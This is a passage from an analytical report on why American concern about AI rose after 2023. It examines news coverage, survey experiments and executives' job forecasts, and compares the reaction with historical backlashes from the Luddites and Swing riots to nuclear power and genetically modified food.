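Other research on tone is mixed. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, studied 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, and found that they were generally positive and became more so between 2022 and 2024. *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots* (2024) reports that journalists' tweets became more positive after ChatGPT's release. But *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes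 work by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who found that the release intensified negative sentiment in the news. Coverage grew enormously and danger became a more common theme, but there is no good evidence that AI news became mostly negative.

### Is American news about AI unusually negative?

Americans read more negative news about AI than people in some other regions, but their news about other subjects is also more negative. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to rate 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024. The articles came from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. In North America, 33.1% of AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of articles about other subjects. In the other three regions, the shares were 12.8% to 14.7% for AI articles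 and 14.9% to 24.5% for the others.

Piper and Pearman also looked at the moral of each story. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than articles from elsewhere to have a cautionary moral, for example one that stressed risk or the need for regulation. The gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers allowed for the generally more negative tone of North American news.

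These figures don't show that news explains why some countries are more concerned about AI than others. The study leaves out Germany and France, where attitudes to AI improved, and few people in China get their news from English-language outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) roughly compares more countries and reports that outlets in Israel and India wrote less about AI's social, economic and environmental risks than outlets in the United States, Britain, Australia and South Africa. Israelis and Indians are less concerned about AI than Americans and Australians, but so are South Africans, even though their outlets covered these risks more than Israeli and Indian outlets did.

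### Does following the news change people's minds?

Before ChatGPT, Americans who followed technology news became more favourable to AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 1,936 adults from a probability panel in March 2020 and with 1,205 of them again about six months later. Among people who had started with the same attitude, those who followed technology news nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more supportive of AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those who rarely did.

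Brewer and colleagues suggest that people who followed technology news were absorbing the main message of the coverage. In 2020, 55% of news stories about AI presented it as a source of progress, and 33% as something that could get out of control. If coverage shapes opinion in this way, a shift towards stories about danger could have made people more negative in 2023. But people choose what they read, and those who followed technology news may have been warming to AI for other reasons.

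The same survey suggests that people remember dangers more readily than benefits. When interviewers asked what first came to mind about AI, 13% of people mentioned a danger such as surveillance or job loss and 9% mentioned progress, although progress was the more common theme in the news. If people remember dangers better, more coverage could make them more concerned even if its tone stays the same. Someone who saw a random 2% of the articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected would have seen about one article a month that used language about danger before ChatGPT's release, and seven or eight a month after it.

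Films seem to affect opinion of AI mainly in combination with other influences. About 11% of people in the 2020 survey mentioned science fiction when asked about AI, often *The Terminator*, but watching science fiction did not by itself change support for AI. It was associated with more favourable changes in support among people who also followed technology news, and with less favourable changes among people who often talked about technology with friends and family. Brewer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which support was lowest among people who both read about AI as a threat and saw pictures of menacing film robots.

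### What experiments with headlines and forecasts found

Experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, because chance decides who sees which story. For Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 10,800 people took part in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Most were American and 1,500 were British, and all came from Prolific's opt-in panel. They saw one of the following:

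- five headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival
- five about present harms such as bias and misinformation
- five about AI's benefits
- no headlines at all

Headlines about human survival raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The effect was less certain on a 10-point scale. People did not become less worried about present harms, which they considered more likely than a catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

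An effect of 0.28 points is large enough to matter. If answers on such a scale typically vary by about 1.2 points, it equals 0.23 standard deviations. If feelings about AI follow a bell curve, the rise in concern from 38% to 52% in 2023 equals a shift of about 0.36 standard deviations. Five headlines would then have moved one specific belief about two-thirds as far as eight months of events moved general concern. But Hoes and Gilardi questioned people right after they read the headlines and did not test how long the effect lasted. A belief that AI could cause a catastrophe also differs from general unease about AI in daily life.

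Forecasts about jobs had less effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth saw no date. Together, the forecasts slightly raised worry about job loss, but only the 2060 forecast had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers suggest that people found the distant date more believable. Support for retraining or a basic income hardly changed. With about 600 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

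What people read about AI and jobs can also reduce their concern. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans, most of whom saw automation as a major threat to employment. A randomly chosen group became less concerned after receiving scientific findings about automation's likely effects on the labour market.

Stories about job losses may affect trust in democracy as well as attitudes to AI. ScienceBlog describes experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Those who imagined a future in which AI destroys more jobs than it creates trusted democratic institutions less than those who imagined the opposite.

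Threats close to daily life seem to concern people more than the end of humanity. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public involvement in AI policy, argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting action and that people become more concerned when they hear about job disruption or damage to relationships and mental health. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought present harms were more likely. The May 2023 extinction statement may therefore have influenced the public less than its prominence in the news suggests.

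### Can news explain the jump of 2023?

AI was often in the news during the eight months between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023. Xian and colleagues found a surge of articles about companies' products in mid-February, after Google announced its chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft added one to Bing. Articles about regulation and security peaked in early May, when the heads of large technology companies met White House officials. In the same week Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind chatbots, said he had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Both open letters also appeared between the surveys, and the Hollywood strikes began.

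News coverage probably affected attitudes because few people had tried the technology. Only about one in six American adults had used ChatGPT by the summer of 2023, so most must have learned about it from the media or from other people. News coverage could also explain why pensioners became as worried as workers.

The timing nevertheless leaves several problems:

- **News may have followed public interest.** Ryazanov and colleagues found that the number of articles rose and fell with Google searches about AI. Editors publish more about a subject when readers are already curious, so some of the coverage may have been a result of the public's interest in ChatGPT.
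- **Concern did not keep rising.** Americans went on hearing more about AI after August 2023, but concern stayed level. If news caused the jump, it must have done so mainly by helping people form a first opinion.
- **Worry about extinction came before the letters.** Monmouth had already found most Americans worried about it in January 2023.

Evidence from Switzerland has the same weakness. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that Swiss people became less willing to accept AI between 2022 and 2023 and wanted more human control over it. The researchers think media coverage of chatbots' errors played a part and may partly explain why opinion changed more in some language regions than in others. But they did not test this, and the effect of the coverage is hard to separate from that of the chatbots themselves because the Swiss encountered both at the same time.

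Timing alone cannot show whether concern would have grown less if journalists had written less about AI, or written about it more positively. ChatGPT would still have existed, students would still have used it for essays, and screenwriters would probably still have gone on strike. If coverage caused the jump in concern, concern should have grown most among people who follow the news closely and least among those who avoid it. The closest available figures do not support this, since concern rose no more among people who had heard a lot about AI than among those who had heard a little. This evidence is weak, however, because someone who had heard "a little" in both surveys could still have read much more about AI by the second.

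### The dispute over executives' forecasts

The most prominent warning about jobs came in May 2025 from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. He told Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In a US labour force of about 171 million, those rates would mean 17 to 34 million unemployed people, compared with about 7 million at the time.

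Krugman puts AI companies' predictions of upheaval first among the reasons why people dislike AI. He argues that the companies made these predictions because they were profitable. Investors would pay for a technology that was about to transform the economy, and other companies would rush to buy it for fear of being left behind. In his account, the executives realised only later that they had also frightened the public. He cites Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who has criticised the habit of announcing the end of white-collar work while demanding ever more power for data centres.

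Amodei told Axios that companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" the threat from AI. He also said that its producers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). His stated aim was to give lawmakers and workers time to prepare.

A year later, some executives sounded less alarmed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned in June 2025 that entire categories of jobs could vanish. In May 2026 he said that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than expected and that he was "delighted to be wrong about this", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. Amodei had begun to describe automation as a way to make workers more productive. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, links the change in tone to OpenAI's and Anthropic's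 plans to sell shares to the public.

In the same week, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah still warned a conference at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labour on a very large scale (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, 2026). Two months later, Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026). His claim does not refute Amodei's forecast, which runs until 2030.

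It is unclear whether the executives meant what they said. Softer forecasts before a share sale fit Krugman's account, but they also fit Altman's explanation that the evidence had changed. Executives may also have both believed their warnings and profited from them. Many signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were academic scientists with no AI product to sell, so at least some of the alarm was probably sincere. Executives do seem to have misjudged the public, as Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports that those at several leading AI companies were surprised by how negative opinion had become.

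Amodei's forecast came too late to have contributed to the 2023 jump in concern. It also had no visible immediate effect on general concern. Pew began a survey 12 days after the interview and found that concern was no higher than it had been the previous August.

The forecasts may have had more influence on people's expectations about jobs. *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. Gallup and Pew found smaller increases over similar periods. But slow hiring and the use of more capable AI at work during those months may also have contributed. Menon and Zhang's results give another reason to doubt the forecasts' influence, since predictions of change within a few years did little to alter people's expectations.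 However, their participants read forecasts from an unnamed group of experts, and a warning from the head of an AI company may carry more weight.

### Could fear of job losses cause them?

The economist Robert Shiller, who won a Nobel Prize for work on asset prices, argued in a June 2026 essay for the *New York Times* that frightening stories about AI could themselves reduce employment. He wrote that when millions of people base decisions on negative expectations, "fear can actually help birth the reality".

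Suppose 100 households in a town each start saving an extra $200 a month because they are afraid of losing their jobs. Local businesses lose $20,000 a month in sales, enough to pay five workers $4,000 each. If the businesses dismiss those workers, the fear has come true even though no machine has replaced anyone. Employers' expectations can have the same effect. A company that expects AI to do its junior work next year may stop hiring graduates now, before it has bought any software that could replace them.

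Shiller's main example is the Great Depression. Only about 2% of American households owned shares in 1929, so the stock market crash alone could not have made the country so poor. In Shiller's view, the greater damage came when people grew uncertain about their future income and cut their spending. Roytburg adds that Shiller cites research on a 1935 radio address by President Franklin Roosevelt, after which spending rose in cities where more people were exposed to radio.

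Shiller blames technology executives in particular. Fox Business' *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy* quotes the essay's closing appeal to Silicon Valley's leaders. Shiller concedes that talk of dangerously powerful AI may help them sell it, but warns that selling it would be far harder in a recession. He agrees with Krugman about the commercial appeal of such talk. If Shiller is right, however, even an honest warning could do harm.

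The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that fear of AI has caused many job losses. Shiller relies on reports that this fear is making a hiring freeze worse. But US hiring was already slow by June 2024, almost a year before Amodei's forecast, so the forecast cannot have started the slowdown. Lichtinger and Hosseini also found that junior employment fell at companies adopting generative AI relative to other companies. General fear does not explain this difference, because frightened consumers would have cut their spending at both groups of companies.

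## How earlier backlashes against technology compare

Earlier backlashes against machines that threatened jobs usually weakened when work was easy to find, as the moderation hypothesis predicts. The American automation scare of the early 1960s faded as unemployment fell. In 1830s England, threshing machines set off fewer riots where farm workers lived near a factory town. But opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified food had little to do with jobs, and it persisted or grew when the economy was strong.

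The evidence for the older cases is thin. Modern opinion polling began in the mid-1930s, so historians rely on pamphlets, newspaper articles and records of riots for earlier attitudes. These sources show what the angriest people did and what educated people wrote, and neither group was typical.

### The Luddites, 1811–1816

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the Midlands and the North. Britain was then at war with France, trade was poor and bread was expensive, though nobody counted the unemployed. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, argue that later accounts greatly exaggerate the Luddites' fear of being replaced. In Nottingham, workers cared more about low wages and working practices. In Lancashire, machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the wool-croppers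 of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth, clearly set out to slow mechanisation. Workers' leaders of the period also complained of long factory hours, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of work.

The British authorities ended the Luddite protests by force. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged many Luddites, according to *The Luddites Were Wrong Then and They're Wrong Now* (2017), an article from the American free-market foundation FEE.

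Historians still dispute whether machines caused mass unemployment in this period. Mokyr and colleagues find no evidence that they did. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* disagrees, citing the loss of hand-spinning. In 1770 the trade employed about 8% of the British population, nearly all of them women, and spinning machines eliminated it within a few decades. In 1851 less than 1% of the population worked in the new factory jobs, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. In the 1830s a government commission asked parishes about women's work. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and another 14% reported none.

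Those replies came from an inquiry into poor relief, so local officials may have had reason to stress how little work there was. Still, Schneider also compared places that a traveller had described around 1770. Women could find work in nearly all of them then, but by the 1830s half of the places reported little or irregular work for women. The two views are partly compatible, because total employment can hold up while one large group loses its work. Even Mokyr and colleagues accept that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity, so a worker could have been right to fear that the machines would hurt her own prospects even though the country later benefited.

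A trade can also disappear without many dismissals. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) presents research on English bootmaking, based on census records from 1851 to 1911. Mechanisation eliminated 152,000 jobs for craftsmen and created 144,000 others, but it rarely displaced existing bootmakers. Instead, young men stopped entering the old trade. American companies that adopted generative AI have similarly cut junior jobs by hiring fewer people.

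### The Swing riots, 1830–1832

The Swing riots are the closest thing to a historical test of the moderation hypothesis. English farm workers burned farm property, attacked officials and broke threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties in *Rage against the Machines*. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. Winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere.

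Caprettini and Voth located the machines from newspaper advertisements and farming surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without. This gap alone does not prove that machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where workers were restless, for example, which would make the gap too small. The researchers therefore used differences in soil:

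1. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat.
2. Wheat was harder to grow on heavy clay, so farmers there bought fewer machines.
3. Before 1830, parishes with heavy soil had about as much unrest as others.
4. In 1830–1832 they had less, most plausibly because they had fewer machines.

Parishes with only heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded threshing machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with none, allowing for other differences. That is about 6.4 riots per recorded machine, which seems far too many when the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The ratio is inflated because the records miss most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 (11%) had machines advertised in newspapers beforehand. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

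Caprettini and Voth tested whether access to other work weakened the link between machines and riots by dividing the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link was only about a third as strong. This comparison is well suited to testing the moderation hypothesis because people faced the same technology under different job markets. The link was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or a few sheep. Both results suggest that people protest less against a machine when they have something else to live on.

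Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive because the soil method was too weak to use on half the parishes, so they had to rely on simpler correlations. Riots also measure protest rather than fear. A labourer near a mill town may have hated the threshing machine as much as the rioters did but left to work in the mill instead.

Machines were not the only grievance. About nine in ten parishes that rioted had no recorded threshing machine, though many must have had unrecorded ones. Mokyr and colleagues argue that the rioters were as angry about cheap Irish labour as about the machines, but Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to test this.

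The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out few of them. But the rioters may have got some of what they wanted. Mokyr and colleagues count the riots among the few cases in which political action slowed mechanisation. *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier working-paper version of Caprettini and Voth's study, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The 2020 article does not repeat that finding.

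### The machine debate of the 1930s

American alarm about machines in this period began when the job market was good. In February 1928 the *New York Times* blamed labour-saving devices for unemployment under the headline "March of the machine makes idle hands". Unemployment was only 4.2%, according to Kevin Baker's essay *The Future of Work, a History* on Portside. That figure is a later estimate, since the government did not begin its monthly unemployment survey until 1940.

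The Great Depression turned this worry into a national debate. Unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, and many people thought machines had caused the slump by producing more than people could buy. The mayor of Palo Alto wrote to President Hoover that industrial technology was a "Frankenstein monster". In the winter of 1932–33 there was a brief craze for Technocracy, a movement that wanted to replace prices with a system based on the energy needed to make each product. Its supporters blamed the economic system more than any particular company.

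Economists in the 1930s disagreed about how much of the unemployment machines had caused. Mokyr and colleagues quote the labour economist Ewan Clague, who expected in 1935 that machines would go on displacing workers faster than employers could reabsorb them. Edna Lonigan of the Department of Labor wrote in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines" and blamed the failure of prices to adjust. The Second World War largely ended the argument, because factories needed all the workers they could find. Clague's forecast failed largely because of this demand for workers, not because machines had become less productive.

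### The automation scare, 1955–1966

"Automation" was a new word in the early 1950s, and it alarmed people more than the machines it described. In a speech reprinted in FEE's *More Machines Mean More Jobs* (1955), Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of US Steel, described a recent poll of more than a thousand factory workers. They favoured "more new and improved machines" by about three to one, but opposed more automation by three to two.

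Fairless argued that "improved machines" and "automation" were the same thing and that propaganda had frightened the workers. He ran a company that wanted to automate, and he gave no details of how the pollster had chosen the workers. The workers may also have understood "automation" well enough, since it suggests a factory without workers, while "improved machines" suggests a better tool. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about polls on AI, because people who like voice recognition or a better search engine may still react badly to the term "artificial intelligence".

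Organised labour was not hostile to automation at first. In 1955 a congressional subcommittee heard from union leaders as well as managers over nine days of hearings, and no witness opposed it. The subcommittee's report, *Automation and Technological Change* (Joint Committee on the Economic Report, 1955), noted that automation was arriving at a time of prosperity and high employment, which made adjustment less painful, and warned that a recession could make it much more painful.

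A short but severe recession soon followed in 1957–58, and another in 1960–61. Unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, according to Conversable Economist, a blog on economic policy. *Time* magazine ran an article called "The Automation Jobless", and President Kennedy asked Congress for money to retrain workers. *Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) describes a 1963 *Life* magazine photograph of a machine tool surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. New York's newspaper printers had just been on strike for 114 days, partly over computerised typesetting. The writers and actors who struck in 2023 had similar worries about software, but unemployment was then less than 4%.

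Some people feared idleness more than poverty. The sociologist David Riesman proposed a federal Office of Recreation to help Americans cope with the leisure he expected them to have, according to The American Interest. In 1964, a group of 35 activists, academics and technologists wrote to President Johnson that computers would break the link between work and income, and called for a guaranteed income for everyone.

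Johnson set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that year, when unemployment had already fallen to about 5%. *Confronting Automation*, by the historian Andrew Meade McGee, describes how the administration turned to economists for guidance amid an "automation panic" in the press and among the public. The commission reported in February 1966, when unemployment was 3.8%. It concluded that weak demand had caused the high unemployment of earlier years, while technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs. It also surveyed 36 major industries and found that 16 were unlikely to see any automation in the next decade.

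The debate then stopped "almost in an instant", according to The American Interest, as unemployment fell to 3.4%. No pollster had asked the public the same question about its fears over time, so this describes what politicians and writers discussed rather than what most people felt. The Vietnam War and civil rights were also taking up politicians' and writers' attention. Still, the scare grew in a slump and faded in a boom, as the moderation hypothesis predicts.

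Public alarm about automation had followed the unemployment rate more closely than the effects of machines. Automation badly hurt American industry after the recession of 1973–74, when hardly anyone was still discussing it. Akst cites research by the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009. Trade and other changes contributed to that fall.

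### Nuclear power and genetically modified food

Americans' support for nuclear power has not followed the job market. In the mid-1970s, more Americans supported building nuclear plants than opposed it, but opinion turned after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Gallup has asked about nuclear energy since 1994, when 57% were in favour. Opinion was evenly divided in 2001, when unemployment was just over 4%, and support reached its record of 62% in 2010, when unemployment was nearly 10%. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that support was 55% in 2023 and 61% in 2025. Unemployment was low in both years.

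Gallup found that support for nuclear power tended to rise when oil was expensive, so people seem to have weighed the danger against what they would gain from the electricity. A good job market does not seem to have made them more relaxed about it, since support was not at its lowest in 2010, when jobs were scarce.

Many people who accept nuclear energy do not want to live near a plant. Gallup (2026) reports that 63% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area in 2001 and 53% did in 2026. A majority was opposed in all six surveys that included the question, and unemployment was below 6% each time.

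Few shoppers thought genetically modified food threatened their jobs, so the backlash against it is easier to separate from worries about employment. Europeans turned against it in the late 1990s, while unemployment in the European Union was falling. The mad cow disease crisis had just damaged their trust in food regulators. From 1998 to 2004, the EU approved no new modified crops for cultivation. The share of Americans who told Pew that modified food was worse for health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018, while US unemployment fell from just under 5% to about 4%.

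The rise in concern about AI in 2023 is therefore not unusual for a technology that worries people for reasons other than work. It seems unusual only when compared with the reactions to threshing machines and automated factories, which people feared would take their jobs.

### Three kinds of technological anxiety

Mokyr and colleagues divide historical worries about technology into three kinds:

- **Machines will replace workers.** This could cause unemployment and greater inequality, at least in the short run.
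- **Technology will degrade human life.** In the 19th century, critics thought factory work was dehumanising. More recent writers have feared that people would lose their sense of purpose if work disappeared.
- **Progress is nearly over.** On this view, too little new technology will arrive to keep living standards rising.

Americans have the first two kinds of worry about AI. They fear for jobs in general, and they fear that AI will make people lazy, less creative and less close to one another. The second fear has a precedent in Adam Smith, who warned in 1776 that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations becomes stupid and ignorant. Smith blamed dull work, whereas people who worry about chatbots think the mind will weaken because software does the interesting work.

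The third kind is almost absent from public opinion. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly. Speed also mattered to the economist James Steuart, who, as Mokyr and colleagues note, argued in 1767 that machinery normally caused unemployment only when it arrived very suddenly.

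Some common fears about AI do not fit any of the three. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Others worry about fakes, fraud or losing control of AI. Mokyr and colleagues mention the old literary theme of uncontrollable technology, but they concentrate on worries that economists have debated, and they wrote in 2015, when economists had said little about deepfakes. These fears are more like the fear of a nuclear accident, in which a technology harms people who never chose to use it.

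Mokyr and colleagues observe that anxiety about technology has often appeared when economic growth was weak, as in the 1930s and 1970s. The 2023 jump in concern about AI does not fit that pattern, because the American economy was growing.

### Did Americans usually welcome new technology?

Krugman argues that the hostility to AI is exceptional because Americans have generally greeted new technologies with optimism. He says Gottfried and colleagues wrongly imply that AI is getting the usual reception when they write that people often meet new technology with "a degree of curiosity as well as skepticism".

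Krugman's main evidence is from 1999. In April and May of that year, Pew Research Center's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters* asked 1,546 adults whether various inventions and social trends had been changes for the better or for the worse. These are some of the results that Pew Research Center published:

| Invention | Change for the better |
|---|---|
| Radio | 96% |
| Car | 91% |
| Computer | 87% |
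| Email | 71% |
| Internet | 69% |
| Mobile phone | 66% |
| Nuclear energy | 48% |
| Fertility drugs | 43% |
| Nuclear weapons | 19% |
| Cloning of sheep | 15% |

Krugman is right about information technology. In 1999, when the internet was still new to most people, more than two-thirds approved of it. By contrast, Gottfried and colleagues found that only 16% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one.

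But Krugman's claim is too broad if it covers every new technology. Fewer than half of Americans approved of nuclear energy, and 49% called the cloning of sheep a change for the worse. Unemployment was only a little over 4% at the time, so a strong economy did not make people welcome everything scientists produced. Pew's sentence about curiosity and scepticism fits the whole list better than Krugman's, though it is too vague to predict which inventions people will dislike.

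The comparison between 1999 and 2026 is also biased against AI. In 1999 Pew asked people to judge changes that had already happened, while in 2026 it asked them for a forecast. People who value email may still dread the next invention. By 1999 people had also had most of a century to see the benefits of the radio and the car, and had largely stopped thinking about the jobs those inventions had destroyed. When YouGov asked in 2026 about effects on people's own lives so far, the answers about AI were more positive than the forecasts in Pew's survey, but still far less positive than those about the internet.

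Few early polls asked questions that would allow a better comparison, so nobody knows what share of Americans were more concerned than excited about computers in 1965 or the internet in 1995. In 1999 the Center for the Digital Future's *Does the Internet make the world a better place?* project began asking whether "new communications technologies" had made the world better or worse. The question gave pagers as one example, and the researchers later had to change the wording.

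A later Pew survey shows that people can like a technology even when they are gloomy about nearly everything else. At the end of 2009, half of Americans viewed the decade generally negatively and only 27% positively, yet many thought the internet, email and mobile phones had been changes for the better, according to MarketingProfs. Unemployment was about 10% at the time, whereas Americans grew more worried about AI while the job market was strong.

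Americans may never have welcomed AI as they did some other technologies. When Cambridge Reports asked about it in 1987, twice as many Americans expected AI to do more harm than good as expected it to do more good than harm. In 2023, people may have stopped judging AI as they judged computers and begun judging it as they judged nuclear power or cloning.

### Which case is closest?

This table compares the episodes on the same four points:

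| Episode | Job market | Main fears | Who was distrusted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, England, 1811–1816 | Poor trade in wartime; no unemployment figures | Low pay, worse working practices, loss of skilled trades | Employers | Troops and executions |
| Swing riots, England, 1830–1832 | Little winter work, especially near threshing machines | Loss of winter income | Farmers, landowners and local authorities | The army and mass trials, though mechanisation may have slowed |
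| Machine debate, United States, 1928–1941 | Good in 1928, then about 25% unemployment in 1933 | Permanent unemployment, overproduction | The economic system | Wartime demand for workers |
| Automation scare, United States, 1955–1966 | Good in 1955, 7.1% unemployment in 1961, 3.8% in 1966 | Job losses, too much leisure | Employers, though union leaders accepted the machines | Faded as jobs grew and other issues took over |
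| Nuclear power, United States, since the 1970s | Both good and bad | Accidents, radiation, waste | Power companies and regulators | No clear end; support recovered but most still oppose a local plant |
| Genetically modified food, Europe and the United States, since the 1990s | Often improving | Harm to health and nature | Seed companies and regulators | No clear end; strict rules in Europe |
| AI, United States, since 2023 | Low unemployment, but slow hiring from mid-2024 | Job losses, weaker thinking, fakes, loss of control | Technology companies and government | Still under way |

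The automation scare seems similar to the backlash against AI, except in how it tracked unemployment. In both cases people expected computers to replace office workers as well as factory workers, unions struck over new software or equipment, and reformers called for retraining and a guaranteed income. But the automation debate ended as unemployment fell towards 3.4%, whereas concern about AI jumped in the same months that unemployment reached 3.4% again.

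The backlash against nuclear power is a better match for the 2023 jump. People opposed nuclear power because of fears that having a job could not relieve, and their opposition continued in both strong and weak economies. Distrust of the people in charge also mattered. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly.

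The comparison with nuclear power fails in three ways. Opinion of nuclear power worsened after highly visible disasters, but no comparable AI disaster preceded the 2023 jump in concern about AI. People also use AI themselves. By February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day, which gives them far more chances to change their minds than people who see reactors only on the news. And AI threatens jobs in a way that nuclear power never did. Young adults' worries since 2024 have more in common with the automation scare, or with young men's decisions not to enter bootmaking. Those worries might ease if employers began hiring again.

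Opponents of nuclear power could also fight each plant over its site and licence, which opponents of chatbots cannot do. Data centres give people a similar target. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 18 points more than opposed a nuclear plant (Fortune, 2026). Part of the gap may be due to wording, since Gallup mentioned in its nuclear question that the plant would provide electricity.
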